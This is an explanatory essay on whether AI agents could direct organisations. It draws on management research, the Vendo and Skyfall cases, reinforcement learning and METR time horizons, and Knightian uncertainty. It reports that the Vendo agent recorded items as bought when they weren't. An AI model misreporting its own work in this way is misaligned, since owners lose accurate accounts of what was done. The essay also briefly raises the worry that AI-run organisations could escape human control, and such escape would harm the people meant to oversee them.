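# What AI systems would need to run an organisation on their own

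## What it means to direct an organisation

Directing an organisation means choosing its aims and strategy and committing its money and people to them. In a large company the chief executive usually does this, under a board that acts for the shareholders. In a small business the owner often does it alone. For decades computers only helped with this work, by keeping accounts and forecasting sales. Language models later drafted plans that managers could accept or reject. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and AI companies put AI systems in charge of simulated businesses and a few real shops and start-ups. Whether an AI system could run an organisation on its own is a question for management research, economics and law as well as computer science, because some of what a firm needs from its leader has little to do with calculation.

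### Advising, carrying out set work and directing

If the manager of a firm that sells software by monthly subscription asks an AI system whether the price is too low and then decides what to charge, the AI is advising. If the manager chooses a new price and has the AI change the billing system, write to customers and deal with their replies, the AI is doing assigned work, because someone else chose the goal. An AI that directs the firm decides for itself to look at price this month rather than the product or the advertising, chooses the new price, puts it into effect and decides what to do with the proceeds.

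Difficulty doesn't separate these roles. Rebuilding a billing system is set work even if it takes a skilled programmer weeks, while a fairly dull decision to stop advertising in one city is directing. In practice, the roles can be hard to tell apart. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it has handed over the job, whatever their position on the organisation chart. An AI given a fixed advertising budget and a sales target has some room to choose, though it chose neither the budget nor the target.

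*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes most tests of AI systems as having a clear goal, a short stretch of action and quick feedback. Running a company also requires setting priorities, dividing scarce resources and changing course as conditions change, so the researchers built a simulated company and market in which an AI makes the management decisions for 500 days. They still set the aim by scoring each run on the cash left at the end. The AI chooses strategy, prices and spending, but not the company's purpose, which many real owners would also want to decide themselves.

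### Agents and the software around them

A language model can't run an organisation by itself, because it only takes in and produces text, keeps no memory between calls, and stops after each answer. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives the common definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. An agent is therefore a model that uses tools and reads the results in a loop, without a person approving each step.

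In the subscription firm, the loop would work roughly like this. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a query for last month's cancellations. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer record. The model then writes another request, perhaps for other data or to change a price. This continues until the model stops requesting tools or the harness reaches a stopping rule.

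Engineers use the word "harness" in different ways. Some, as Hugging Face notes, use it only for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it more broadly, to cover the loop, the tools, the handling of context and the guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the world in which the task takes place. A company's environment is its customers, suppliers, rivals and bank.

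Memory matters much more for running a company than for a chat. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a working folder, a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of every simulated week, their harness wiped the agent's action history and kept only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit. A price change made in week three would still be in the company's database in week ten, but the reason for it would survive only if the agent had written it down.

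People can also set limits through the harness. Anthropic suggests that actions which are hard to reverse can wait for a user's confirmation. If payments need confirmation, a model that would otherwise have spent the money can only recommend how to spend it. An AI's role therefore depends on its permissions as much as on its ability. In an engineering post from December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. But an agent can be quite free in how it does a task and still have no say in which task it does, which falls well short of directing a firm.

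### What chief executives do all day

Management textbooks long described the job as planning, organising, coordinating and controlling. In *The Manager's Job* (1975, reprinted in 1989), Henry Mintzberg doubted that those words described anything observable. For the research behind his 1973 book, he had spent a week with each of five chief executives, timing their activities with a stopwatch. The executives ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology firm and a maker of consumer goods. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only one of their 368 conversations was general planning unconnected to a specific issue.

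Five people for five weeks is a small sample, though *Mintzberg was Right!* reports a replication with four other top managers that supported the original in all important dimensions. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria had the assistants of 27 chief executives log their employers' time in 15-minute blocks for three months, nearly 60,000 hours in all. The executives spent 21% of their working time on strategy, 25% on reviews of business units and departments, and 25% on developing people and relationships. Their companies were very large, with average revenue of $13.1 billion, and all 27 had attended the same Harvard workshop, so the figures may not apply to a café or a ten-person start-up.

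Mintzberg found that allocating resources was messy, although it is the part of the job that looks most like a problem for a computer. Before approving a proposal, an executive had to weigh its effect on other decisions, whether the organisation could afford it, whether influential people would accept it, and how a quick refusal would affect the subordinate who had spent months on it. Executives often simplified the choice by judging the person instead of the proposal, and approved whatever someone they trusted brought them. Mintzberg also argued that one head should authorise the important decisions, because splitting that power produces a disjointed strategy.

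Directing an organisation also means settling conflicts between departments, such as when sales wants a discount that finance won't fund, or two divisions claim the same engineers. Porter and Nohria warn that a chief executive will have to settle such disputes endlessly if the company's structure is at odds with its strategy. Choosing people may matter even more. Looking back, the executives in Porter and Nohria's programme most regretted setting too low a standard when choosing the managers who reported to them.

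The head of a firm also represents it. The executives Mintzberg studied spent 12% of their contact time on ceremonial duties and had to keep directors, shareholders and consumer groups informed. Porter and Nohria found that executives spent 30% of their time with outsiders but only 3% with customers, a figure that dismayed most of the executives when they saw it.

Some of the habits recorded in executives' time logs exist only because one person has about sixty working hours in a week. An AI agent wouldn't need to copy those habits, such as splitting the day into nine-minute pieces. It would be harder to replace the information executives get by talking to people. Mintzberg's executives spent 78% of their time in oral communication and valued gossip because it arrived early, and much of what they knew was not in any file. Decades later, Porter and Nohria found that face-to-face meetings still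 took up 61% of working time. An agent with perfect access to a firm's databases could miss a good part of what the firm's head knows, unless people tell it or it can listen to their conversations.

Mintzberg also complained that managers' ways of deciding stay locked in their heads, and that words like judgement and intuition are "merely labels for our ignorance". He didn't rule out describing how managers decide, and his earlier article *Managerial Work* (1971) had called for researchers to model the manager as a programmed system.

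### A price rise

The subscription firm has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and it gains no new ones. Each month 3% of them cancel. The firm raises the price to $22, and monthly cancellations go up to 5%. Suppose everyone pays at the start of the month and those who leave do so at the end. Revenue in month *n* is then

- at the old price: $20 × 1,000 × 0.97^(*n*−1)
- at the new price: $22 × 1,000 × 0.95^(*n*−1)

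| Month | Revenue at $20 | Revenue at $22 | Total so far at $22, compared with $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $22,000 | +$2,000 |
| 2 | $19,400 | $20,900 | +$3,500 |
| 5 | $17,706 | $17,919 | +$5,359 |
| 6 | $17,175 | $17,023 | +$5,208 |
| 10 | $15,205 | $13,865 | +$1,505 |
| 11 | $14,748 | $13,172 | −$71 |
| 24 | $9,926 | $6,762 | −$34,197 |

The price rise looks successful for five months because monthly revenue is higher than it would have been at the old price. In the sixth month, 774 subscribers remain instead of 859, and monthly revenue falls below what the old price would have brought in. Total revenue falls behind in the eleventh month. Over the whole life of the subscriptions, leaving aside costs and interest, the old price brings in $20,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $667,000, while the new one brings in $22,000 ÷ 0.05, or $440,000. To at least match the old price's total, the firm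 would have had to keep monthly cancellations at or below 3.3%.

Before the price rise, nobody had the 5% figure needed to project this result in a spreadsheet, and no rule would have supplied it. Nor could anyone be sure how long the extra cancellations would last. If they stop after four months, because the customers who mind about $2 have all gone, the firm keeps 92% of the subscribers it would otherwise have had, each paying 10% more, and monthly revenue stays about 1% higher for good. If they stop after five months, monthly revenue settles about 1% lower. Someone also had to think of other options, such as a rise to $21 or a cheaper annual plan. The value of each outcome depends on the aim. An owner with a loan to repay in month five might take the extra $5,359 knowing what comes after. Judgement means deciding, where no rule gives the answer, which options to consider, how likely and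 how good each outcome is, and when to commit.

Cancellations would give a sign of the mistake long before revenue, which falls every month under either price and can't be compared with what the firm would have earned at the other price. The firm would see 50 cancellations by the end of the first month where it expected 30, and chance usually moves that figure by five or so. But a rival might have cut its own price in the same month, so the cause would still be uncertain. Keeping half the subscribers at $20 would give clearer evidence. After one month, the firm would expect about 15 cancellations in that half and 25 in the other, which could happen by chance, but after three months it would expect about 44 and 71, which seldom would. Good evidence would therefore take three months to collect, plus any revenue the firm gave up by charging half its subscribers less.

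Feedback is information about the results of past decisions that can improve later ones. In the simulated company built by Chen and colleagues, this information is indirect and delayed. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would be willing to pay, so it has to infer both from subscriptions, cancellations, support records and posts on simulated social media. A mistake shows up weeks later as lost customers and a worse reputation. By then the agent may have changed several other things, so it can be hard to tell which decision was the mistake.

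In an ordinary firm, the chief executive answers for the lost $34,197, even if a pricing team chose the price. Porter and Nohria say that chief executives remain accountable for all the work of their organisations, and that the board is their boss. The board can ask why nobody ran a trial on half the customers, and it can cut the executive's bonus or end the appointment. If the firm misled customers about the price rise, a court or regulator may also get involved. Accountability means having to give reasons for decisions and bear consequences for them, in law and in the eyes of others. An agent that set the price could probably give its reasons, perhaps in more detail than a person would remember. It is harder to say who would bear the consequences. A dismissed model would lose no salary or standing in its community, so the loss would fall on the owner, whoever put the agent in the role,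 or conceivably the company that built it.

### Four views

People who argue about putting AI in charge of organisations disagree about different parts of that example, and some hold more than one of these positions. One view is that better models, tools and testing will be enough, because an agent with sufficient practice and good data will learn to foresee the cancellations as well as an able executive does. Another is that some business judgement cannot be computed, because in a new situation nobody can list the possible outcomes or put probabilities on them, and more data about the past won't change that. A third is that whoever is in charge must be answerable, so a person has to hold the post however good the agent's decisions are. The last is that people should not put AI in charge even if it is capable of the job, partly because organisations that can run without people could slip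 out of human control, possibly with catastrophic results.

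## The view that better models, tools and testing will be enough

People who hold this view see the failures of AI-run businesses so far as ordinary engineering faults. An agent sells below cost because nobody gave it a list of costs, or repeats a mistake because it no longer has last month's notes. Anthropic's office vending agent lost money in 2025, and The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that most models went broke in the simulated company built by Chen and colleagues. They argue that human managers also need price lists, minutes of meetings and years of practice, so needing such help doesn't show that AI can't run a firm.

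This expectation predates current AI agents. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI work, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, deal with a manufacturer, write the listing and revise the product as buyers responded. Suleyman expected AI to manage this with a few human interventions within about a year, and with none in three to five years, or between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, starts with chatbots and ends with "organizations", meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

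Heads of AI companies have since said similar things about their own jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the economist Tyler Cowen in November 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive. That month, Sundar Pichai of Google told the BBC that a chief executive's work may be one of the easier things for an AI to do one day. Both men's companies sell AI, and interview remarks are weak evidence. Suleyman's test is more useful because anyone can check the bank balance, though a single tenfold gain could be luck.

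### Faults and remedies

Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy things for attendees. Vendo came from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI in charge of real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, with dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

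Better records and tools are the obvious remedy. If the software running the model marks an order as placed only when the supplier's confirmation arrives, the model can't change the order's status just by writing that it placed the order. It can also look up open orders instead of relying on memory. A pricing tool can reject any price below cost. Such checks prevent errors of fact, but they don't help anyone decide what to stock.

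To stop an agent from skipping steps, the firm writes procedures, such as a rule that the agent must look up cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It adds a rule whenever a new kind of mistake turns up, but a new rule can undo an earlier fix. *ESCROW* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining such rules, replayed four successive 15-day batches of feedback from a working business system, with 210 cases in each. Over four rounds of revision, the success rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.70 when resolved cases weren't carried forward, but stayed near 0.84 when each revision was checked against them. The agent handled new cases about as well either way. Programmers have long tested new code against old bugs in the same way.

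Memory that lasts between sessions should let an agent learn from its own history. In *SPAR* (2026), an agent that sells to merchants writes a note after each session on what happened, why, and what to try next, and reads it before meeting the same merchant again. A language model also assigns a cause to each outcome before the system changes the playbook it uses with all merchants. The subscription firm would need that step to separate the effect of a rival's price cut from the effect of its own price rise. But the cause the model assigns is a guess, and a wrong guess goes into the playbook as a lesson from experience. A purpose-built memory system may also not be the best way to keep this history. In tests across six fields, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found that leaving earlier material in the model's input worked better.

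Dividing the work among several agents keeps each agent's record short. Andon Labs gives each of its businesses a lead agent, with others under it for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Dividing work this way creates disputes like those between departments in human firms. At a business owned by the start-up Skyfall AI, a growth agent assigned a website update to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back, and the two kept passing it back and forth. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the system now has a coordinating agent that settles such disagreements.

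Those four remedies change the software around the model. Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score usually adds up rewards over time and counts later ones for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward in each month and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If revenue is the reward in the subscription firm's choice between $20 with 3% monthly cancellations and $22 with 5%, the old price scores $20,000 ÷ (1 − 0.97*γ*) and the new one $22,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95*γ*). The new price scores higher only if *γ* is below about 0.855. So a developer who set *γ* at 0.8 would train the agent to raise the price, and one who set it at 0.99 would train the agent to keep it at $20.

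Most training and testing also resets the environment after every task, but in a business the effects of one task carry over into the next. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable when effects carried over in this way. Training on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, including in settings they hadn't trained on. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that agents should also keep learning after release, because conditions keep changing. It names the lack of good benchmarks as one of the main barriers.

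The last remedy is a simulator, because a real firm can't try a strategy a thousand times. *MiniCorp* (2026) couples a simulated market to a firm staffed by agents in standing roles, and can save the state of both and replay it under a different decision. The subscription firm could then compare its revenue at $20 and at $22 from the same starting point. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), a model has to decide whether to pay for evidence or for a short, noisy pilot before it submits a plan for changing a company. It gets only one attempt and no score until the end, so the benchmark tests planning rather than learning by trial and error.

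Any simulator is limited by how realistically its customers behave. MiniCorp says that the usefulness of its records depends critically on how faithful the simulated market is. If the subscription firm has never charged $22, its own data can't show how many simulated customers should leave at that price.

### Petersson's estimates and the shadow company

At a Fortune conference in June 2026, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, estimated that AI could already take over a vending-machine business, and could take over something like a Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in perhaps five. In Lichtenberg's account, the timelines differ because of regulation and physical unpredictability, not intelligence. Petersson expected AI to be smarter than humans within two or three years anyway.

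Some experience supports the figure for vending machines. Petersson said that the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. The other two figures are guesses, and his company builds such agents. He also said that his agents do best in the simplest operations and get overwhelmed by a hundred requests at once. Walmart has about two million employees, so a good deal would have to change in two years for agents to run it.

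His advice to large companies, which is easier to act on, is to build a shadow copy of the firm, let an AI run it alongside the real one, and see where it fails. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and it would expose plenty of ordinary faults, such as an agent that overlooks a contract or pays an invoice twice. But it would be a poor test of strategy. Suppose the shadow firm raises its price and the real one doesn't. No customer sees the higher price, so nobody learns how many would have cancelled, and from then on the real firm's accounts no longer match the company the AI is running. To test strategy, the firm needs a simulator or a trial on real customers.

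### Skyfall AI's variant

Skyfall AI agrees that engineering can solve the problem but doubts that larger language models will do it. Two of its three founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, earlier co-founded Maluuba, a research lab that Microsoft bought in 2017. When Skyfall AI announced its plans in July 2026, it argued that language models do not capture cause and effect in a business, and that they can write a sensible memo about advertising without being able to work out how more advertising would affect sales, staffing and cash over the following year.

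Its answer is an "enterprise world model", which predicts the firm's next state from its present state and a possible action (*p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)). For the subscription firm, the state would include the number of subscribers and the cash in the bank, the action would be the new price, and the model would have to predict the cancellations. A planner can run thousands of sequences of actions through the model and pick one. *Business World Model* (2026) makes a similar proposal.

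Skyfall's researchers have published evidence of weaknesses in language models. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with people at running a simulated theme park. Human experts did 11.4 times as well as the best AI systems on the easy setting and 15.3 times as well on the medium one. *World of Workflows* (2026) found that leading models struggled to predict what their actions would do inside a company's software. Both papers tested models that are now about a year old, and their evidence against language models doesn't show that another method works.

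There is also some evidence against learned models. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) used 27,243 recorded changes in business software from 64 generated organisations. Models that had learned the software's behaviour did worse once an organisation changed its rules, while a model that read the current rules as it worked held up better. This is a serious objection to using learned models for internal systems, whose rules are written down. Skyfall's case for learning is stronger for predicting how customers react to a price, because there are no written rules to read.

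Skyfall also built Morpheus, a benchmark for agents that must keep learning in a simulated warehouse that never resets. As gmagazine describes it, the software injects faults such as missing data at rates from 5% to 30%, and changes demand and fault rates at set times without telling the agent. The reward is

*R* = 0.5*r*_f + 0.25*r*_l + 0.25*r*_p

where *r*_f is zero with no failures and negative otherwise, *r*_l is 1 minus the ratio of actual to planned cost, and *r*_p is the share of capacity in use. The researchers trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, with four learning methods. All four ended far below the ceiling of 0.50, and two of them generally adapted only to the first set of conditions.

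The ceiling is too high, however, because a warehouse could reach it only with zero costs. A warehouse with no failures, full throughput and costs exactly on budget would score 0.25. Morpheus still shows that standard methods perform badly in a changing business, but the published results include neither the strongest language models nor an enterprise world model, so they can't show which approach is better.

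The company planned to carry out its real test on a business it would buy. In July it offered up to $1 million for a small online business, whose revenue it aimed to double within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would sign the purchase documents, set up banking and file taxes. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Pasupalak spoke of moving on to businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps the next year.

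On November 9, 2026, Skyfall AI announced that its system, Steve, was running three businesses it had acquired. Steve's world model is a program, built from the firm's records, that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs. Proposals can include a forecast, which Steve compares with the result to revise the program. A separate "policy engine" checks every action against the owner's rules before it runs. The engine can allow the action, allow it and notify the owner, require approval, or block it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval above that.

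A human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, which is much more than the paperwork the July plan left to people. Steve does part of the job of directing a firm, within limits set from above. Suleman was already cautious in the summer, when Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* quoted him as saying that people should always remain accountable to some extent.

The results are a vendor's claims. Skyfall says the first business's monthly revenue grew 2.3 times over the last quarter, which would already beat the July target. The second had been shrinking for five years and has stabilised, though Stanciuc reports that its revenue is still 3% lower than at purchase. The third had been on the system for a week. Skyfall names none of the businesses in its announcement and gives no costs or profits, so heavy spending on advertising could explain the growth. Skyfall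 also says Steve had run the first two for "over two months", so the quarter may include some weeks before Steve took over. The company promised public dashboards for each business, which might provide some of the missing figures. Even full accounts couldn't show how much of the growth was due to Steve without similar businesses under human managers for comparison.

### How long a task AI can finish

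The best-known evidence that models are improving fast enough comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes over it. It runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. It says nothing about how long the AI itself spends working.

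At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current horizon at about one human working week, reached by models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growing from a working week to a working year, about 50 times as long, takes between five and six doublings. If the trend held, the horizon would reach a year in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

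Time-horizon estimates are rough because there are few long tasks to test models on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even an exact figure might not apply to running a firm. Most of these tasks come with a definition of what counts as finished, whereas much of a chief executive's work is deciding which tasks are worth doing. A 50% success rate is also a more serious problem for a company that can't start again after a failure. If a year's work were ten such tasks in a row and every one had to succeed, the chance of success would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance would be higher for a manager who notices and repairs mistakes, but some mistakes, such as signing a ruinous contract, can't be undone.

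METR has begun to test models on less clearly defined work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, and both are usually true of a change of strategy.

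The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in messy real work than the charts suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Those who expect better engineering to be enough can answer that it still grew. But the data come from research work at companies full of AI specialists, and an ordinary firm would probably get less out of the same models.

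## The view that some business judgement cannot be computed

Some economists and management scholars doubt that engineering will ever be enough. Better memory, training and simulators help an agent learn from what has already happened, but a firm's biggest decisions are often about things nobody has tried. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory about something new and then look for the evidence. They were partly answering the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had advised replacing people with algorithms whenever possible.

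### The formula and a product launch

Textbooks reduce a decision to a list of possible actions, *a*, and a list of states, *s*, that the world might turn out to be in. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility:

*EU*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result would be if the firm took action *a* in that state.

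Suppose the subscription firm is thinking of launching an add-on for accountants. If demand is strong, the firm will make $300,000 after costs. If demand is weak, it will lose the $100,000 it spent on development. The managers put the chance of strong demand at 40%. They could also pay $10,000 for a pilot first, and to keep things simple the pilot always gives the right answer. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the formula gives these results:

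| Action | Strong demand (40%) | Weak demand (60%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Launch now | +$300,000 | −$100,000 | +$60,000 |
| Run a pilot, launch only if demand is strong | +$290,000 | −$10,000 | +$110,000 |

Launching now is better than doing nothing if the chance of strong demand is above 25%. The pilot is better still, because it has a 60% chance of sparing the firm a $100,000 loss. A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic. People who say business judgement can't be computed are talking about deciding which rows and numbers to put in the table.

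### Probabilities that nobody knows

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described two dependable ways of finding a probability. The first is to calculate it, as a gambler can do for a fair die without throwing it. The second is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires among many similar houses, because it can't calculate the odds of a fire. Champagne makers likewise know that a fairly constant share of bottles will burst in the cellar each year, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight thought that calculation was practically never possible in business, and that counting worked only for some hazards.

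The firm has never launched an add-on for accountants, so it has no past cases to count. Its managers have to act on what Knight called opinion, which lies between ignorance and full knowledge. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research*, by Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues, reviewed 238 articles from the past 60 years and found no consensus on how to define the term.

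If the managers can say only that the chance of strong demand is between 10% and 60%, the expected result of launching now ranges from a loss of $60,000 to a gain of $140,000, so the formula gives no answer. A more cautious rule picks the action whose worst result is least bad, which here means doing nothing. A computer can follow that rule just as easily, but somebody has to choose the rule and the range.

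A missing column would be worse. A large software company might give away the same tool and take the firm's existing customers. If the chance of that were one in ten, and the other two chances shrank in proportion, a loss of more than $540,000 in that case would make launching worse than doing nothing. Managers who hadn't thought of the free rival would still calculate an expected gain of $60,000.

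In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems that they say limit the use of AI in new ventures. For the launch, this roughly means that the managers know too little about accountants (actor ignorance), demand may depend on events that nothing in the present determines (practical indeterminism), and someone may invent a product that makes the add-on pointless (agentic novelty). Rivals will also react to the launch and to what they expect the firm to do next (competitive recursion), so acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicted. For example, if every rival bought the same AI forecast of an unserved market, that market would soon be served.

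Standard economic models assume that a decision-maker can list every possible state of the world. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) argues that this assumption generally fails in a system that keeps producing new kinds of things, and that people living inside such a system have to replace their theories as they go.

All of this is true of human managers too, and their record is not impressive. Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights*, a sceptical essay on the subject, quotes figures showing that about a quarter of new firms fail within a year and more than 70% within ten. A founder can use those figures to estimate the risk of failure, since even an original venture is a new firm. But it also belongs to other classes, such as add-ons for professionals or launches in a recession, and each has its own failure rate. Peter Klein, an economist at Baylor University, makes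 this point about fire insurance in the Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists*. Whether a house is wood or brick presumably matters more than its colour, which presumably doesn't matter at all, but someone has to judge which features are relevant. An AI would have to make the same judgement, though it could compare far more classes than a person could.

AI can also help a firm identify possibilities it has overlooked. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, suggest using it to scan a firm's surroundings, propose alternatives and model scenarios. A model that has read about thousands of failed products might well have thought of a rival offering its product for free. Anyone can also turn a vague belief into a number by asking at what odds they would bet on it. But it is often hard to know which question to ask, as *Communicating effectively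 under Knightian norms* points out, and a precise answer to the wrong question is not much use.

So if Knight is right, no amount of computing can produce a reliable probability when the evidence for it doesn't exist. But this limit applies to people as well as machines, and it would favour people only if they had some other way of coping. Knight didn't claim to know of one. He found the way people make practical decisions very obscure, and wrote that they do a lot of irrelevant mental rambling and then discover that they have made up their minds.

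### What an outcome is worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat AI as an improvement in prediction, so it helps estimate *p*(*s*), the probability of state *s*. Somebody still has to supply *u*(*a*, *s*), the value of taking action *a* in that state. They call this work judgement, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

How much an outcome is worth to an owner depends on more than the dollar figures in the table. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling feels equally good. On that assumption, an owner with $1 million would find launching now as good as having $1,042,600 for certain, and should prefer it to doing nothing. With the same forecast, an owner with $120,000 should prefer doing nothing, because a failure would leave them with $20,000, which makes launching only as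 good as having $67,600 for certain. An owner might also care about things that have no price, such as keeping the support team together.

Agrawal and colleagues treat judgement as laborious because each possible state needs thought. The launch has two states, but if its success depended on ten yes-or-no questions, it would have 1,024 states. They find that better prediction makes judgement more valuable as long as judging isn't too difficult. With very many states, the effect depends heavily on whether prediction becomes good enough to automate the decision.

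In Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), Klein distinguishes derived judgement, which is deciding within goals and limits that others have set, from original judgement, which is setting the goals and taking responsibility for the outcome. In his view, AI is good at derived judgement but cannot choose the goals for which it calculates.

Most hired chief executives don't freely choose their company's goals either. The owners or the board decide roughly what the company is for, and a good executive finds out what they want. An agent could do some of this by asking the owner how much she is prepared to lose, putting cases to her that she hadn't considered, and inferring her priorities from earlier decisions. It would sometimes misjudge what she wants, as a new manager would.

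An agent may also be able to propose aims. A language model will write several purposes for a new company if asked. Klein would presumably say that these are sentences and not the model's own ends. But people also pick up their aims from parents, colleagues and books, and it is hard to say what test would separate the two cases. A weaker claim still holds, and it matters for anyone setting up such a firm. The owner's wishes aren't in the market data, and she may not know them herself until a choice comes up. Better forecasts won't reveal them, so the agent needs someone it can ask.

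### A theory before the data

The table also doesn't show how anyone came to think of accountants or of a pilot. The pilot adds $50,000 to the expected result of launching, but no calculation using the other two rows would have produced the idea of a pilot.

Felin and Holweg's main example of a new option is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Anyone who relied on the existing evidence would have bet against the Wrights. The brothers identified three problems to solve, which were lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. They found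 that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg call a gap between belief and existing evidence a data-belief asymmetry. A founder may also need to believe something the existing data doesn't support, because competitors can read the same data.

They don't think a language model could have done this. They imagine one trained on everything published by 1633. Nearly all of that text puts the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's reply to Galileo would be that he was deluded.

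Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sort strategic reasoning into four levels. For the subscription firm they might look like this:

1. Forecasting how many subscribers it will have if nothing changes.
2. Estimating what a familiar action, such as a bigger advertising budget, would do.
3. Working out what would happen if it borrowed a way of charging from another industry.
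4. Devising a business that doesn't exist yet, with an account of why it would work.

Their examples of the top level are Sam Walton's design of Walmart and Steve Jobs's Macintosh. They say AI can help at that level, but that framing the problem and composing a theory to solve it is still a distinctly human activity.

The example of flight favours Felin and Holweg's argument, and they admit that they chose it opportunistically. Many other inventors have believed in their machines as firmly as the Wrights did and been wrong. Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. Having a theory therefore gives founders an advantage over an AI agent only if their theories are right more often than the agent is.

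Galileo won his case by observation rather than by reading. Through a telescope, he saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce. A model limited to existing texts couldn't have made that observation, but an agent that can order observations might. The subscription firm's agent could offer the add-on to fifty accountants and see how many pay a deposit. In *The Context of Entrepreneurial Judgment*, Foss and Klein describe entrepreneurship as an essentially experimental process because of uncertainty, a description that fits an agent with a budget for trials fairly well.

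Felin and Holweg's account of how models learn is also out of date. They described systems trained to predict the next word in human text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards an answer that works, whether or not anyone has written it before.

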